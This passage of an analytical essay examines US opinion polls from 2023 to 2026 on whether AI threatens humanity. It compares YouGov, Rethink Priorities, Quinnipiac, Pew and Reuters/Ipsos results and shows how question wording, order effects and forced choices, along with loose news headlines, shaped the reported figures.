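The August results got more attention because they showed a large change. The technology news site TechNewsWorld quoted Pew's Alec Tyson calling it "a notable shift in public opinion", and the figures support that description. The site also wrote that AI had concerned "only 38%" of Americans in December, but that figure counted only people who were more concerned than excited. Another 46% felt both equally.

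Fox News reported that people who had heard a lot about AI were "16 points more likely" to be mostly concerned, but left out that the comparison was with the same group in December. The sentence reads as if people who knew more about AI were more concerned. They were less concerned in August, when 47% of people who had heard a lot were mostly concerned, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little.

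## Public First, YouGov and Quinnipiac polls on danger to humanity, March to May 2023

Apart from Monmouth's, pollsters asked the best-known questions about AI and human survival at the end of the four months after ChatGPT's release, or soon after. By April the Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and the open letter had all been in the news. None of these questions has a baseline from before ChatGPT, so they measure how many people were afraid in spring 2023 but not how much fear had risen.

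The earliest of the polls, an online survey of 2,052 people by the polling firm Public First in March, found the least fear. AI Impacts includes it in its list of polls of the American public but warns that the firm may have an agenda. Of seven dangers over the next 50 years, AI ranked sixth for how much it worried people and last as a risk to civilisation. While 56% were worried about AI, only 28% thought there was a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilisation.

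Public First also asked how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct within a hundred years. The median answer was 1%, the third lowest of six options, so people who had no idea could have chosen it by picking something near the middle. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Three months of news can hardly explain a fifteenfold difference. Most people had probably never put a number on this before, and their answers seem to have come from the format of the question.

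### YouGov's two polls on the end of the human race

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not concerned at all, while 13% gave no opinion.

YouGov's 46% is nine points below Monmouth's 55%, but Monmouth's interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 56% in Monmouth's. The comparison is rough because the two pollsters used different methods and wording, but it gives no sign that the news of February and March made many more people fear extinction.

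The question came last of three. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The pause question quoted the open letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could easily have produced an order effect. After comments on social media and from journalists, YouGov ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April with several changes:

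- It dropped the question on human intelligence and moved the one on a pause to after the questions on extinction.
- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern. The 10% who answered "impossible" skipped the question on concern.
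- It asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.
- It surveyed 1,000 adult citizens instead of a much larger sample of all adults.

This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again for a total of 46%. The share who were not concerned, including those who thought it impossible, rose from 40% to 47% because fewer people gave no opinion.

The matching results suggest that the quotation from the letter had not created the concern. They aren't conclusive, because YouGov made all its changes at once. Removing the quotation may have lowered concern while opening the survey with a question about the end of humanity raised it. The second poll also had a margin of error of about three points, which could have hidden a small order effect.

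YouGov tested the quotation's effect on the pause question more directly by randomly giving each person one of three wordings. Support for a pause was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when the question added the critics' reply. Each wording went to only about 330 people, so differences of less than about seven points could be chance, but a large effect would have been visible.

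### AI among other causes of extinction

AI ranked fifth among the nine causes for concern. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. Below AI came an act of God at 42%, an asteroid impact at 37%, a global inability to have children at 31% and an alien invasion at 25%. One person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and these people made up about a fifth of everyone who was concerned about AI.

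YouGov had first asked about extinction in general, and only 43% were concerned. That is lower than the figure for AI alone, although anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it.

For AI the gap is three points, which could be chance, but the full list of nine causes is much stronger evidence. Only 17% were concerned about none of them, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% therefore expressed concern about a particular way humanity could end after expressing none about its ending in general. Naming a danger seems enough to make many people say it concerns them, and every existential-threat question about AI names the danger.

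A third YouGov poll that month, *Emerging Technology* (2023), surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from 19 to 23 April and asked about computers more intelligent than people "attacking humanity". It found 17% very concerned and 32% somewhat concerned, or 49% in total. Another 15% were not asked because they had already said that computers would never be more intelligent than people. The total was only three points higher than for extinction, even though an attack need not end in extinction.

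### The age gap

In the second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In the Monmouth University Poll, the oldest group had been the most worried.

Much of YouGov's age gap has little to do with AI. Young adults were also more concerned than the oldest group about extinction in general (62% to 29%), and more of them thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a decade (30% to 13%). The age gaps for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion were about as large as the AI gap, though there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Use of AI may explain some of the rest. Regular users are probably younger, and 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

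This does not explain why Monmouth found the reverse. Chance could explain much of the difference among young people, because Monmouth interviewed so few of them. The difference among older people is far too large to be due to chance. Monmouth found that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, about twice YouGov's figure for people aged 65 and over.

A more likely reason is how each pollster reached people. Monmouth telephoned them, while YouGov's online panel probably includes few older people who are uneasy with computers. Rethink Priorities (2023) found in an online poll that people who seldom used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI. If that holds for older people, YouGov's older respondents were less concerned about AI than others their age.

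Opt-in panels can also give misleading results for young adults. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of a probability sample and found 3%. Careless answers may also have raised concern among YouGov's young respondents, but they probably weren't the main cause. To raise the share concerned from 30% to 60%, more than four in ten young respondents would have had to answer "concerned" without thinking.

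Other polls that spring fit this explanation. In Rethink Priorities' online survey, older people were less likely to think AI might cause extinction. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll in May, adults generally viewed AI as destructive, except for the youngest.

### What "concerned" measures

Rethink Priorities objected that YouGov's question could mean several things. People might say they were concerned because they thought extinction likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they felt anxious about it.

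To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and everyday worry in its April survey, which it ran through Prolific, an online pool of survey participants. Its report gives both 14 and 21 April as the date. Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to estimate how each kind of person would answer, and weighted the estimates by each group's share of the US population.

| Question, April 2023 | Share |
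|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, no time limit (YouGov) | 44% |
| Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

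The first two rows weaken the objection, because the result fell by only two points when YouGov asked about likelihood instead of concern. Some people may have kept their two answers consistent, since one question followed the other. The large drop comes between the second and third rows, where Rethink Priorities added a time limit and used a different answer scale. Many people who thought AI would probably end humanity may have been thinking of a distant future.

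For other dangers, though, people's concern did not match how likely they thought the danger was, as Rethink Priorities described. In YouGov's poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. People also rated an asteroid impact as more likely than AI to end humanity, but fewer were concerned about an asteroid than about AI. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern and seventh by likelihood.

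The 4% in the last row shows that very few people put AI first, much as in GovAI's list of risks five years earlier. It doesn't show how many others were worried about AI, because people could choose only one cause, and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who ranked AI a close second counts the same as someone who thought the idea absurd.

Rethink Priorities' question about everyday worry is a better measure of how much the fear mattered to people. It asked respondents how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. 72% answered "only a little bit" or "not at all", and about 8% worried a lot or nearly all the time. The question covered every harm from AI, so the share who often worried about extinction must have been smaller.

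People may also have hidden their fears to avoid looking foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. The difference could mean that a few people kept quiet, or only that people overestimate how alarmed others are.

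### Quinnipiac's forced choice

Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,819 adults from 18 to 22 May and asked whether AI was a danger or a benefit to humanity. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), 54% said it was a danger, 31% said it was a benefit, and 15% chose neither, with a margin of error of 2.3 points.

This forced choice had no option for people who expected great benefits and a small chance of disaster. Comparisons with other polls suggest that the lack of a middle option inflated the 31% more than the 54%.

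In Pew's June 2026 poll, which offered a middle option, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, offered only two options for AI's effect on daily life, and 55% chose more harm while 34% chose more good. The negative shares were similar, but the positive share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll.

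Polls in 2023 showed a similar pattern. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, and only 19% stayed neutral, while 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. The questions and samples also differed in other ways, but people in the middle seem to lean towards expecting more good when a question pushes them to take a side.

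The majority for "danger" is therefore fairly solid, but "danger to humanity" could mean mass unemployment or a flood of false information as well as extinction. As in other polls, few people expected to suffer personally, with 24% of workers concerned that AI might replace them.

Quinnipiac's result cannot show any change in opinion since ChatGPT's release. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares its figures on job worries with those of May 2023 but none earlier, so the 2023 poll was probably the university's first on the subject.

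### The headlines of May 2023

The Hill wrote in its headline that most people thought AI "could" threaten humanity, and in its second paragraph that they thought it "will". Quinnipiac had instead asked people to choose between danger and benefit, so someone who chose "benefit" might still have agreed that AI could threaten humanity.

A week earlier, Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) went further, describing the public as "pretty terrified". It covered a poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, in which 61% thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% did not. The poll surveyed 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023).

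Reuters and Ipsos had asked people whether they agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk. This is close to asking whether AI is an existential threat, but the wording, like that of Morning Consult's question in 2017, made people more likely to agree, and it covered only what AI could do. In the same poll 52% said AI was bad for humanity, so at least 9% accepted that AI could endanger humankind without calling it bad for humanity.

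The poll also doesn't support the word "terrified". Meyer reported that 32% of evangelical Christians and 24% of other Christians strongly agreed, so most of the 61% probably agreed only somewhat. Other outlets made similar changes. Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), a reprint of the Reuters story, dropped "could" from its headline but kept it in the text. Washington Examiner's *Majority sees artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, new poll shows* described most Americans as "convinced" that AI could threaten civilisation.

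### The same questions since 2023

YouGov has continued to ask about AI causing the end of the human race. The later figures come from its November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov 2023) and from YouGov (2025).

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
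| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Concern did not exceed its April 2023 level in any of the later polls, although AI became far more capable in those two years. The six-point rise in spring 2025 is about as large as chance could produce, given a margin of error of four points in the June poll and probably a similar one in March.

Liberals and conservatives have since diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, little changed from 45%. Another YouGov poll in 2026 found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question did not mention AI, so the result is not directly comparable.

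Respondents to Quinnipiac's later polls also became more negative about AI. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% that September. The releases of April 2025 and March 2026 report no question on human survival, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

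That total of 73% can't be compared with the 54% of May 2023, because the earlier question asked people to choose between danger and benefit. It isn't comparable with YouGov's series either, because people can more easily be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race, as YouGov's question put it. A July 2023 poll had already found a similar level of concern. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, 76% were at least somewhat concerned, on a scale with three degrees of concern and only one answer for no concern.

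Many of Quinnipiac's respondents may have been expressing a general unease. In March 2026, when Quinnipiac asked only how concerned people were about AI, 38% were very concerned. In September, the same share were very concerned about human survival. Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents.
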